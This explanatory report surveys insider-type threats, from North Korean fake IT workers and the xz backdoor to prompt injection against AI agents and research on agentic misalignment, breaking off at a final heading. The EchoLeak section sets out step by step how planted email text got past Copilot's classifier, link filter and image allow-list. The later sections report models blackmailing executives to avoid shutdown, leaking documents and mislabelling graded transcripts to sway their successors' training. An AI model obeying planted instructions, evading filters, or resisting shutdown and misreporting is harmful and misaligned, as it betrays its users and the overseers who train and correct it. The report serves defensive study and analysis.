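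Each scheme took in an average of only $40,000 to $50,000 per company, although the department says a single worker can earn up to $300,000 a year. Either many of these jobs end within months or investigators have traced only part of the pay.

Nobody has a good count of the whole programme. Volz reports in *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream* that CrowdStrike, a security company that worked with the FBI on the Texas operation, says it found an average of two new cases a day in September 2026. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers thinks that is a small part of the total. He may be right, but the company sells protection against this threat, and its figure depends on how many networks it watches and how closely.

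Most of the people who go to prison are helpers. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* lists Matthew Knoot, who received 18 months, and Erick Prince as the seventh and eighth American laptop-farm hosts sentenced in five months. Eight of the Wangs' co-defendants were still at large in April. Prosecuting hosts at least targets a part of the scheme that North Korea cannot supply from abroad, since someone in the United States has to sign for the laptop. But there are many potential hosts, because the workers look for Americans in financial trouble, according to the FBI.

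### Proving who a remote applicant is

Identity proofing means establishing that a claimed identity is real and that the applicant is the person it belongs to. A stolen identity easily passes the first test. The government service E-Verify, for example, compares the details on a new employee's hiring form with federal records, and a real American's details will usually match. A background check has the same weakness, because it returns the history of the identity's real owner.

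The second part requires comparing a person with a document, face to face or on a video call. The FBI recommends such live checks along with E-Verify, US passports and multiple forms of identification, but says only that these measures "can raise friction". Workers forge documents for the identities they steal and can put their own photographs beside someone else's name, so a company will learn little from examining a scan sent by email.

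Checking a worker's face several times is harder to defeat than checking it once. If a firm compares the person it interviewed with the person who shows identification, the one who collects the laptop and the one who later joins team meetings, a worker using a false identity has to find a helper willing to pose as the employee for months. The FBI calls layering checks this way throughout employment "identity in depth". Requiring workers to collect the laptop in person would probably add more security than asking for another document, though it makes remote hiring less convenient for the employer.

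A willing helper can still get a stranger past identity checks. Suppose an American applies under his own name, with his own passport, then lets the stranger do the job remotely through a KVM device. Every identity check would be accurate, but the company would not know who was reading its source code. To find out, it has to examine the laptop's activity after the hire.

The FBI lists signs to look for, including remote-desktop programs, KVM hardware, software unrelated to the job, and bank accounts or addresses that change unusually often. None of these is proof, because an honest engineer might move house, change banks in the same month, and use Chrome Remote Desktop to reach her own computer. The FBI advises companies to act on combinations of signs and warns of "unusually high risks" of false positives. It also advises against relying on lists of banned names, partly because a listed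 name may belong to the American whose identity the worker stole.

### The bribed support agents at Coinbase

Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed customer-support staff outside the United States, who already had legitimate access, to copy customer records. Molly White wrote in her newsletter that the agents reportedly earned less than $5,000 a year, and that Coinbase admitted in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission that it had been dealing with the problem for months.

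The agents could see the customer records they needed to answer support requests. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Coinbase Sued Over Bribed Workers’ Disclosure of User Data* (2025), these contained names, postal and email addresses, phone numbers, the last four digits of Social Security numbers, parts of bank account numbers, account data and images of government identity documents. The thieves did not obtain passwords or the private keys that control cryptocurrency. They wanted the personal details so that they could convincingly pose as Coinbase by phone or in writing and talk customers into sending money.

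The Russian technology magazine Хакер's *Представители Coinbase подтвердили утечку данных некоторых пользователей* (2026) reports that nearly 70,000 customers were affected and that the criminals bribed two employees of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, in India. Coinbase's own statements refer only to a group of agents. If two people did take all the records, each copied about 35,000. An agent who helped 50 customers a day would need 700 working days to open that many files for legitimate reasons, so the volume alone should have stood out.

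The criminals demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum for information leading to their arrest, according to TechRadar's *Coinbase reveals insider breach did take place, customer info compromised*. TechRadar also says the incident cost Coinbase $400 million, but that is the top of the company's early estimate of $180 million to $400 million for repairs and repaying customers. Spread over 70,000 customers, the estimate comes to about $2,600 to $5,700 each. At the upper end, the cost per customer is more than an agent reportedly earned in a year, which leaves a briber a lot of room to make an attractive offer.

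That December, Coinbase's chief executive announced the arrest of a former support agent in India (Bloomberg, *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack*, 2025). Customers also sued Texas-based TaskUs for failing to protect their information. A federal judge in New York cut some of their claims in July 2026 (Perera, *TaskUs Trims Claims From Coinbase Breach Suit*, 2026). Coinbase has since confirmed that another contractor improperly viewed the data of about 30 customers. It is unknown whether anyone paid that contractor.

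Better identity proofing would not have helped here, because the agents were who they claimed to be. There may also have been no bribe to discover when they were hired.

### The xz Utils backdoor

Anyone may read the code of open-source software, and volunteers often write its improvements. A maintainer decides which changes to accept, and may give a trusted contributor commit access, the right to change the code directly. Many maintainers know their contributors only by a name and an email address.

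XZ Utils is a free program for compressing files. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 software packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two popular versions of the Linux operating system, used it. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had looked after it for years. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how someone using the name Jia Tan took over much of his work:

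- October 29, 2021: Jia Tan sends a first, harmless change to the project's mailing list. More useful changes follow, and Collin begins accepting them in February 2022.
- April to June 2022: Two accounts, "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens", complain about slow progress and press Collin to hand the project to someone else. He replies that he has long-term mental health issues, that xz is an unpaid hobby and that Jia Tan may take a bigger role.
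- December 30, 2022: Jia Tan adds changes directly to the code, so by this date he or she has commit access.
- March 18, 2023: Jia Tan publishes a release of the software for the first time.
- June 22, 2023: A contributor called "Hans Jansen" submits a small speed improvement that the backdoor will later depend on.
- February 23 and 24, 2024: Jia Tan hides malicious code among the project's test files and publishes version 5.6.0, which contains the backdoor.
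- March 9, 2024: Version 5.6.1 follows, with changes to stop the backdoor causing errors that Linux developers had begun to notice.
- March 25 to 28, 2024: "Hans Jansen" and other unknown accounts urge Debian to adopt the new version, and Jia Tan asks Ubuntu to do the same.
- March 28 and 29, 2024: Andres Freund, a software developer at Microsoft, reports the backdoor privately and then in public.

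The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to most Linux servers remotely. OpenSSH does not use xz, but Debian and several other versions of Linux connect it to a system component that does. This let the backdoor replace the function that checks a user's cryptographic key. Anyone with the attacker's secret key could then run commands on the server without logging in.

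Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, explains that the line that activated the xz backdoor was missing from the public repository. It appeared only in the release packages, which Linux distributors download and build from. A volunteer who read every change in the repository would have found odd test files, which are normal for a compression program, but nothing that used them.

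Freund found the backdoor by accident, after noticing that remote logins were using too much processing power on his test machines. When he timed a failed login, it took about 0.8 seconds with the new version of xz and 0.3 without it. Most of the affected Linux versions were still pre-releases, so few working servers had the backdoor. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, credit the discovery partly to luck, which seems right, since a slightly faster backdoor might have gone unnoticed long enough to reach a large share of the world's servers.

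The complaining accounts were probably fakes. Their email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, not even in collections of leaked data, which is unusual for an address in real use. The evidence about "Hans Jansen" is less clear. Przymus and Durieux leave open whether the June 2023 change was part of the plot, but the account returned in March 2024 to promote the infected version, which makes its innocence hard to believe.

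Collin gave Jia Tan access on the basis of more than a year of real work, more evidence than most employers have when they hire. The work was good, but Collin could not tell from it what Jia Tan intended to do later. Participants at a 2025 meeting on software supply chains, summarised in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), stressed the importance of knowing who develops the software one relies on. An identity check before granting commit access might have deterred an attacker who wanted to stay anonymous. But few unpaid maintainers are equipped to check a stranger's passport, and anyone able to spend two years on a deception could probably borrow an identity, as the North Korean workers do.

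### Why a stolen session looks like its owner

When an employee logs in to a website, the server checks her password and perhaps a code from her phone. It then sends her browser a session token, a long random string that the browser stores in a small file called a cookie. The browser sends the string back with every later request, so she doesn't have to log in again at each click. The server looks up the string, finds her name and applies her permissions.

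A thief who copies the cookie into his own browser sends the same string and gets the same result without needing the password. The code from her phone doesn't stop him, because she has already entered it and the token is the server's record that she did. As with a password, the system checks only that the sender has the token, not who the sender is.

The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026) describes how one group of state hackers obtains such access. They use an earlier victim's hijacked messaging account to invite one of his contacts to a video meeting. The link leads to a copy of Zoom or Teams that the hackers control, where the target sees real webcam footage of the person she knows, secretly recorded when the hackers attacked him. A message in his name says there is a problem with her sound and tells her how to fix it. The "fix"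 installs programs that collect her browser cookies, record her keystrokes and let the hackers back in later. The fake meeting also records her webcam so that the hackers can use the footage on their next target.

The FBI says the group stole more than $400 million in cryptocurrency this way in 18 months, and that agents have seized over 900 of the videos. The hackers have also begun making deepfakes of well-known people, but they still rely overwhelmingly on genuine footage.

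A system can sometimes distinguish a thief from the session's owner. A copied cookie normally arrives from a different computer and often from a different network, and the owner may be using the same session in another city at the same time. The system can require a new login when it detects these differences. Some systems also tie the session to a secret key inside the owner's device, so a copied cookie won't work elsewhere.

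These measures fail when the hacker works through the victim's own machine, as the back door in the FBI's account would allow. The requests then come from the right computer and address, with the right key, much as a laptop farm makes a worker in China appear to be at home in New Jersey. Defenders can then look only for the malicious software itself, which a search of the machine may find, and for conduct that doesn't fit the owner, such as downloading a whole customer list at three in the morning. Such conduct can appear late, as in several cases where the hackers waited months, or more than a year, for the victim's cryptocurrency holdings to grow before stealing them.

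A security officer can also ask the account's owner whether she downloaded the list, and she can say no. But he has to reach her by a route the thief doesn't control, such as a phone number the company already had on file. If he messages her chat account, the thief could answer in her place and reassure him.

### How the routes compare

The table uses times from the cases above where available. Hiring times vary too much between companies to give a single figure.

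| Route | Time needed to gain access | Access gained | Where an identity check could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job under a false identity | As long as the employer takes to hire | Whatever the job brings, including source code and, in one case, export-controlled data | Before the job offer, when the laptop changes hands, and in later meetings |
| Bribed support agent | As long as it takes to find a willing agent | Personal data of nearly 70,000 customers, but no passwords or keys | Nowhere: the agent's identity is genuine |
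| Trusted open-source contributor | 14 months to commit access, 28 to the first infected release | The ability to put code on a vast number of servers | Before commit access, though a borrowed identity might pass |
| Hijacked account | A few messages and one fake meeting | Whatever the victim can reach | Before the meeting, by phoning the supposed host, and again before sensitive actions |

Attackers may switch methods when one is blocked. The FBI says the North Korean workers are turning to paid helpers partly because companies have become better at detecting them. A helper who is paid to take an identity check is more like a bribed support agent than an impostor, and stricter checks may raise his fee without stopping him.

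Hijacking a maintainer's account also gives a hacker the trust that the maintainer has already earned. Earlier in 2026, according to the FBI, the same hackers lured the maintainer of a significant JavaScript library into a fake Teams meeting and came close to infecting the software that the library's users download. Jia Tan needed more than two years to get into a position to do the same.

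## How outsiders steer software that holds trusted access

A hacker who takes over an employee's account has to operate it himself, but an outsider can sometimes get a trusted program to do harm with its own access, without stealing a password. Programmers knew about this problem decades before AI agents existed. They called it the "confused deputy" problem, a name that comes from an accident with a billing file.

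### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. He calls the story "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into a form the computer can run. A customer could name a file where the compiler would write debugging information, which helps programmers find mistakes. The compiler also collected statistics for Tymshare on which features of the language people used, and it had special permission from Tymshare to write them to a system directory.

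Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to put the debugging information. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging information replaced the bills. Hardy doesn't say whether the customer meant any harm.

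The identity check was correct, since the request came from the compiler and the compiler had permission. But the compiler was following the instructions of a customer who had no right to touch the billing file. In Hardy's words, the compiler "serves two masters". Tymshare had authorized it to write the statistics and the customer had authorized it to write the debugging output, but its request to the operating system had no place to specify which authority it was using.

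Hardy explains why having the compiler check the file name first doesn't work well. Customers had good reasons to send output to other directories, so banning that would break legitimate uses. Banning only the billing file would leave every other sensitive file in the directory exposed, and someone would have to extend the ban whenever a new one appeared. He also points out that the code was correct when it was written and became dangerous later, when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. The same can happen to an AI agent that a company first uses to summarise public web pages and then connects to the payroll system.

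Tymshare added a command that let the compiler choose which authority to use for each request. That solved the case of the billing file, but other programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for their own output file. They would have none for the billing file, so they could not make the compiler write to it. Hardy had a commercial interest in this remedy because he worked for Key Logic, which had built an operating system on the same principle, but his diagnosis holds up even if one rejects the remedy.

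### Where an email assistant mixes instructions and data

Suppose an employee has an AI agent that can read her email, search her files and write replies. An outsider could steal data through it as follows:

1. The outsider sends her an email. Most of it reads like ordinary business, but one passage asks the reader to gather confidential material and put it where the outsider can get it.
2. Some days later, she asks the assistant a question about a project.
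3. The assistant's software searches her mailbox and files for related text. It retrieves the outsider's email along with several confidential documents, all of which she is entitled to read.
4. The software joins the developer's standing instructions, her question, the email and the documents into one long text, and passes it to the language model. Instructions and data mix at this step.
5. The model produces its output from the whole text. If it treats the planted passage as part of the task, the output includes the confidential details.
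6. The assistant sends the output to the outsider, or the program that displays it does so by loading a web address that contains the details.

All the permission checks would pass, as they did for the compiler. The file server would receive a request from the employee's assistant, which is allowed to read whatever she can read. The server would have no record that a stranger's email prompted the request.

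The assistant is harder to protect than the compiler in one respect. The compiler received the customer's file name separately from its own instructions, so a programmer could label the name as the customer's and treat it as untrusted. A language model has no such separation, as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: "Everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens". Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a model processes. Developers can put markers around outside text and tell the model not to obey anything between them, but the markers and the warning are more text in the same sequence, and the model may not always follow them.

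Willison coined the term "prompt injection" for this problem by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on websites. In SQL injection, a visitor types part of a database command into a form, such as a search box, and a carelessly written site pastes it into its own command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of an attack on a Microsoft product, argues that no equally reliable fix exists for language models, because ordinary language has no fixed structure to check against.

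Many people use "prompt injection" to include jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its rules, and Reddy and Gujral's examples include a well-known jailbreak of ChatGPT. Willison distinguishes the two. He worries that developers who think prompt injection means tricking a chatbot into giving a recipe for napalm will dismiss it as an embarrassment for the model's vendor. In the email example, however, the harm falls on the employee, who loses her files despite doing nothing wrong.

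### Willison's three conditions for data theft

Willison argues that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads content the attacker could have written, and can send information out.

Removing any one of these three conditions prevents the theft. An agent without private data has nothing worth stealing. If it reads only text from trusted people, the outsider can't give it instructions. If it can't send anything out, it may still follow the planted passage and collect the files, but the files stay inside the company.

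This is hard to do in practice. An assistant that reads email meets two of the conditions from the start, because a mailbox holds private data and any stranger can put text in it. The third condition, a way to send data out, is easy to overlook. An agent that can't send email can still send information to whoever runs a website by loading an image from the site or giving the user a link to click. Willison describes a tool for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, that met all three conditions by itself. It could read public comments from anyone, open private code collections, and propose code changes in public. Those proposals would reveal whatever an attacker had told the agent to include.

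By June 2025, Willison had collected dozens of such flaws in products from companies including OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Anthropic and Slack. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. The model will still follow planted text, so data could leak again if someone finds another route. The fixes also protect only people who use a product as the vendor built it. A user who connects one company's email tool to another's web tool can create the combination without either company knowing.

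The three conditions cover only theft. An agent that can't send data out could still delete files or give its user a false answer because of something it read.

The conditions also don't have to occur at the same moment if the agent keeps a memory between tasks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a malicious document from a routine web search could alter an agent's stored memory and influence unrelated work weeks later. Chu calls this a production incident but describes it only as something that can happen and names no victim. It is still a good reason to apply the conditions carefully. A company that never lets its agent browse the web and open private files in the same session might think it had removed one of the conditions, but notes from Monday's browsing could still be in the agent's memory when it opens private files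 on Friday.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that answers employees' questions using their email, files and chat messages. They named the flaw EchoLeak. Only employees can use Copilot, but an outsider could reach it by emailing one of them.

The attack followed the general path above, but it had to get past four defences. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how:

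- Microsoft used a classifier, a program trained to recognise planted instructions, to screen incoming text. The researchers worded theirs as a request to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let it through.
- Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers. The filter missed some less common ways of writing a link.
- A link would have required the employee to click. The researchers had Copilot include an image instead, because a browser loads images automatically. The image's web address contained the stolen text.
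- The browser would load images only from a list of approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that fetches pages from other addresses on request, so it could pass the stolen text to the attacker's server.

The Teams service was a confused deputy too. The browser trusted it because it belonged to Microsoft, and could not detect that an outsider had chosen the address the service would fetch. Ravia makes a similar comparison for Copilot, likening the email to a program with few rights that uses a more powerful program to open files for it.

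Ravia calls EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack, but the employee did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the malicious email. The researchers made this likely by writing a long email that covered many common workplace topics. In the email, they also asked the recipient not to refer to it, so that Copilot's answer wouldn't list it among its sources.

There is no evidence that any criminal used EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and, according to Ravia, confirmed that no customers were affected. People outside the company have to take its word for this, but Microsoft was probably well placed to check, since the stolen text would have passed through its Teams service. Reddy and Gujral also report no exploitation outside the researchers' tests. They call EchoLeak "real-world" in their title and describe attackers as having weaponised it, but they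 mean that the attack worked against a product in commercial use.

Aim benefits when customers worry about such attacks, because it sells filters meant to stop them. But its claim that customers couldn't have protected themselves through their own settings is plausible, because all four defences belonged to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft has since added options that keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations but make its answers less complete.

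STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) lists a later flaw in the same product, from March 2026, through which an outsider could use planted commands to obtain information. Its severity score is 7.1 out of 10. Microsoft fixed this flaw too and marked it as not exploited.

### The theft of Salesloft Drift's tokens

In 2025, criminals stole a great deal of data through another AI product, Drift, without deceiving the AI. Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, sells software for sales teams. Many companies had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, where they keep customer records, so that Drift could look up and store information.

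These connections commonly use a system called OAuth. An administrator at the customer company approves the connection once, and Salesforce issues Drift a token, which is much like the session token in an employee's browser. Drift never learns the administrator's password, but it has to store a working token for each customer, so a thief who gets into Drift's systems can collect many companies' tokens at once.

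According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the thief got into the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and downloaded code from it. The security firm Mandiant, which investigated for Salesloft, found that the thief then entered Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took customers' OAuth tokens.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thief used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from August 8 to at least August 18. The first queries counted the records of each type, which showed how much there was to take. On August 9, the thief also read email in a very small number of Google accounts that their owners had connected to Drift. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on August 20.

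Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Companies that had connected Drift were exposed to the theft but didn't necessarily lose anything.

Larsen and colleagues believe the thief mainly wanted more credentials. After exporting the records, the thief searched them for passwords and for keys to Amazon's cloud and to Snowflake, a data-storage service. Such credentials end up in customer records because people paste them into support requests. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, searched its own stolen data and found 104 of the tokens that programs use to access its services. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. Each such token could have given the thief access to another company's systems, so the damage from one theft at Drift might have spread well beyond Drift's own customers.

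### Deceived agents and stolen identities

Both Copilot and Drift fit the definition of a compromised insider. In EchoLeak, the outsider directed Copilot itself, whereas the Drift thief used Drift's credentials from another computer without involving the chat agent. The thief could have done the same if Drift had been a calendar program with no AI.

| | Deceived agent | Stolen agent identity |
|---|---|---|
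| What the outsider controls | Some of the text the agent reads | The agent's credential |
| What sends the requests | The real agent | The outsider's own software |
| What limits the theft | The agent's permissions, its filters, and whether the model follows the text | The credential's permissions |
| What the logs show | The right identity at its usual address | The right identity, often at an unfamiliar address |
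| Effect of cancelling the credential | Stops the agent, but the text may work again after it restarts | Ends the outsider's access, though not the use of data already taken |
| Example | EchoLeak | Salesloft Drift |

The logs can help investigators tell the thief's requests from Drift's. Drift's genuine requests came from a known set of internet addresses, so Salesloft told its partners to treat any successful login with a Drift token from elsewhere as suspect. Some of the thief's requests came through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and some came from software that identified itself as a tool for fetching data from multiple Salesforce organisations. The thief deleted the records of the export jobs, but the logs of the queries survived. A similar search would not have found EchoLeak, because the real Copilot opened the files for an employee who had asked it a question.

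Willison's three conditions don't help against a stolen token either. Even if a company had kept every stranger's message away from the chat agent, the thief could still have logged in to Salesforce. Protecting the model doesn't protect the credential, or vice versa.

An outsider can also move from one method to the other. If a deceived agent can read a file that contains passwords, it may send them to the outsider, who can then log in directly and no longer needs the agent to follow instructions.

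### How often planted instructions work

A success rate for prompt injection means little unless the tester reports which version of the model was running, what tools and filters it had, and what counted as success. The definition of success matters because a model that repeats a planted phrase has done less harm than one that has sent out a file. The tester also needs to report how many tries the attacker got and whether the attacker could revise the text after each failure. Ravia's account of EchoLeak shows that the attack worked in a demonstration, but gives no success rate.

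Chu's survey cites a 98.2 percent success rate for MINJA, an attack that plants entries in an agent's memory by sending it ordinary queries. That rate measures how often the injection succeeded, not the chance of a theft, since the agent would still have to retrieve the entry later and act on it. MINJA dates from a 2025 conference paper, so the rate can't be applied to agents built on 2026 models.

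Chu reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tests attacks lasting from one session to the next. An agent could therefore do well on every benchmark in the survey and still be vulnerable to the delayed attacks Chu describes. Chu's search left out most vendor advisories and red-team reports, where AI developers tend to publish tests of their newest models, so the survey gives an incomplete picture of current agents.

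Even a low success rate may offer little protection, because an attacker can usually try again. Willison notes that language models don't respond the same way every time, so a text that fails once may work later. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Willison complains that sellers of filters typically claim to catch "95% of attacks". If that claim is true and every attack the filter misses succeeds, then p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 5 percent. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent, so the attacker has about a 40 percent chance of getting through at least once. After 100 attempts, that chance is over 99 percent. The table gives the same calculation for two lower rates. These figures are illustrations, not measurements of any product.

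| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Real attempts are seldom independent. A filter might always stop 95 percent of wordings and always miss the other 5 percent. Resending a blocked email would then achieve nothing, but an attacker who found a missed wording could use it on every customer until the vendor noticed. The EchoLeak researchers looked for such a wording. Attackers will succeed more often than the formula predicts if they learn from their failures, and less often if defenders block a sender after the first suspicious message.

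Blocking repeat offenders can miss an attacker who tries each target only once. Thompson and Ford illustrate this with a security test of an online bank in 2000. The bank locked an account after a few wrong PINs, so nobody could quickly guess their way into a particular account. The testers instead tried one common PIN, 1234, on a long series of accounts. They got into 3 percent of them without locking any. Someone who sends a single planted email to each of a thousand companies would be just as hard to spot, since each company would see only one attempt.

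A failed attempt is also less risky for an outsider when the target is software rather than a person. The criminals who bribed Coinbase's support agents risked that anyone they approached would report them. An AI assistant that ignores a passage planted in an email will often answer the employee's question as usual, and unless a filter has flagged the email, nobody at the company learns that an outsider tried to steer it.

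## When an AI agent misuses its access without an outside attacker

In the EchoLeak demonstration, Copilot leaked files because an outsider had planted instructions in an email. An AI agent can also leak data, delete it or break into other systems when no outsider has interfered. Its operator then has to work out why it did so, which is hard with people and in some ways easier with software.

### Three causes, and how to tell them apart

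Suppose a company tells an agent to cut its storage bill but leave the customer archive alone, and the agent deletes the archive. The agent may have made an error, such as mistaking the archive for a temporary copy. It may have pursued its assigned goal by forbidden means, if it identified the archive correctly and deleted it because that saved the most money. Or it may have pursued a goal nobody assigned, such as hiding evidence of an earlier mistake.

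The company loses its archive in all these cases, but the fixes differ. Better file labels would prevent the error, but they would do little to stop an agent that reads a rule correctly and overrides it.

The log shows only that the deletion happened. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so an investigator can check whether the rule appears there. This text is useful evidence but not a reliable record of how the model arrived at its action. Martin and Mercer point out that people explaining a decision afterwards may also give a sensible reason that had little to do with it.

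Rerunning the agent gives better evidence. An investigator can restart an agent from the same files and instructions as often as she likes, changing one fact each time, which is impossible with a human insider. The table lists the results each cause should produce. These predictions follow from the definitions, and a real agent may show a mixture.

| Change before the rerun | Error | Assigned goal, forbidden means | Goal nobody assigned |
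|---|---|---|---|
| State the rule more clearly | Misuse mostly stops | Misuse may continue | Misuse may continue |
| Add a permitted way to finish the task | Little change | Misuse mostly stops | Little change |
| Remove the assigned goal | Little change | Misuse stops | Misuse continues |
| Change what the act will lead to, but not the task | No change | Little change | Misuse rises or falls |

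In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) made the last of these changes in an experiment on models that grade other models. They collected 18 transcripts in which a Claude model from the AI company Anthropic had refused, on ethical grounds, an instruction such as helping to maintain a political surveillance system. Other models then had to label each transcript as compliant or non-compliant with the operator's instruction. The correct label was always "non-compliant".

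In one version, the researchers told the grading model that developers would use "non-compliant" transcripts to train future models out of such behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4 percent of 90 attempts. When the researchers said that developers would use the "compliant" transcripts for this instead, it was wrong in only 3.3 percent. The transcripts and the question were the same, so misreading can't explain the difference.

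Errors did play a part with other models. Claude Mythos Preview mislabelled 85.6 percent of cases in the first version and still mislabelled 27.8 percent when the researchers said nothing about consequences. In the latter cases, it often treated a refusal as obedience to a higher rule. When the researchers defined "non-compliant" more strictly, the 85.6 percent fell to 6.7 percent, mainly because the model usually declined to give a label. Models from other developers were wrong far less often, but the comparison favours them because the researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to defend.

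### Anthropic's blackmail and leaking experiments

The best-known experiments on agents that act against their operators date from June 2025. Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that Anthropic tested 16 models from its own lab, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers.

The researchers placed each model in a fictional company, where it could read the company's email and send messages without anyone's approval. In the blackmail scenario, the emails showed that an executive named Kyle Johnson planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. that day, and that he was having an affair. In some versions, the company's new direction also conflicted with the model's assigned goal of serving American interests.

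Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Nolan calls DeepSeek's rate the lowest, but VentureBeat reports rates of 65 to 96 percent for models that faced both a shutdown and a goal conflict, so at least one other model must have had a lower rate.

In another scenario, the models worked for a military contractor and had access to confidential blueprints. When the contractor's new direction conflicted with their goal, all 16 models leaked documents in at least some runs, even though nobody was threatening to replace them.

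Most of these results are consistent with a model pursuing its assigned goal by forbidden means. A model instructed to serve American interests can't do so after someone wipes it, and blackmail might prevent the wipe. In one variation, the researchers told models that a better model with the same goal would replace them, so replacement wouldn't set the goal back. Some still resorted to blackmail, which looks more like pursuit of a goal nobody assigned, to keep running. But some of the models' reasoning expressed doubt that the replacement would really share the goal, and that doubt would make the blackmail a way to protect the assigned goal after all.

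Several models wrote that blackmail was unethical before going ahead, so error is a poor explanation. When the researchers added direct orders, including one not to use people's private affairs as leverage, the blackmail rate fell from 96 percent to 37 percent. That is a large improvement, but one would expect a much lower rate if the models had simply lacked a clear rule.

The researchers then asked Claude to judge whether the scenario was real or a test. It went on to blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs where it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it said it was in a test. This difference may mean that tests make models look safer than they are. But the researchers grouped the runs by what Claude said rather than assigning its beliefs at random, so whatever led it to call a scenario real might also have led it towards blackmail.

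Later work provides more direct evidence. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed the patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent being in a test, the model's blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from zero to about 7 percent. Because the researchers changed the model themselves, the result supports a causal link, though a much weaker one than the gap between 55.1 and 6.5 percent suggests.

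### The objection that the scenarios were contrived

Anthropic's test gave an email agent proof of an executive's affair, a deadline and no one else to consult, which few companies would do. Critics can fairly say that this setup made blackmail the obvious next step. Anthropic's researchers largely agreed, writing that they had deliberately limited the options and forced "binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer better alternatives. They called another scenario, in which most models cancelled an emergency alert and let an executive die, extremely contrived.

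The researchers still defended the experiments as a warning about what could happen once agents have wider permissions. Aengus Lynch, one of them, told VentureBeat that permission barriers keep most current systems from doing such things, and the team said it had seen no cases in real deployments. The team also argued that a problem shared by models from so many developers was unlikely to come from one company's methods.

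Given this objection, 96 percent shouldn't be read as a forecast for an office assistant. But the models always had the harmless option of doing nothing and accepting the shutdown. If an employee blackmailed her boss when he fired her, it would be no excuse that her only other choice was to lose the job.

A more difficult criticism is that the models may have been continuing a story when they produced the threats. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace the behaviour to a gap in training. Anthropic had taught the Claude 4 models to behave well mostly in ordinary chats, with hardly any examples of a model using tools on its own. The researchers suggest that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way an AI in science fiction might. In a similar scenario, the AI misbehaved more often when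 they gave it a name other than Claude. Training on fiction about well-behaved AIs made blackmail rarer, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

Claude's statements about whether the scenario was real can't rule out that it was continuing a story, because a character in a story would also say the events were real. An agent that sends a real threat because it is continuing a story does the same harm as one that sends it out of a grudge.

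The models' own explanations may also be misleading. Many models wrote about self-preservation, which suggested that they blackmailed to survive. *Thought Branches* (2025) tested this by repeatedly removing sentences from the models' reasoning and having the models continue without them. Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to get rid of, usually disappearing for good after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the final decision. The measured effect was about 0.001 to 0.003 in KL divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, or roughly two to four percentage points for an evenly balanced yes-or-no decision. Sentences that laid out a plan to use the affair had more influence.

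This is evidence against a survival motive that acts through the written reasoning. A survival motive could still affect behavior without appearing in the text, and removing sentences would not detect it.

### What newer models do

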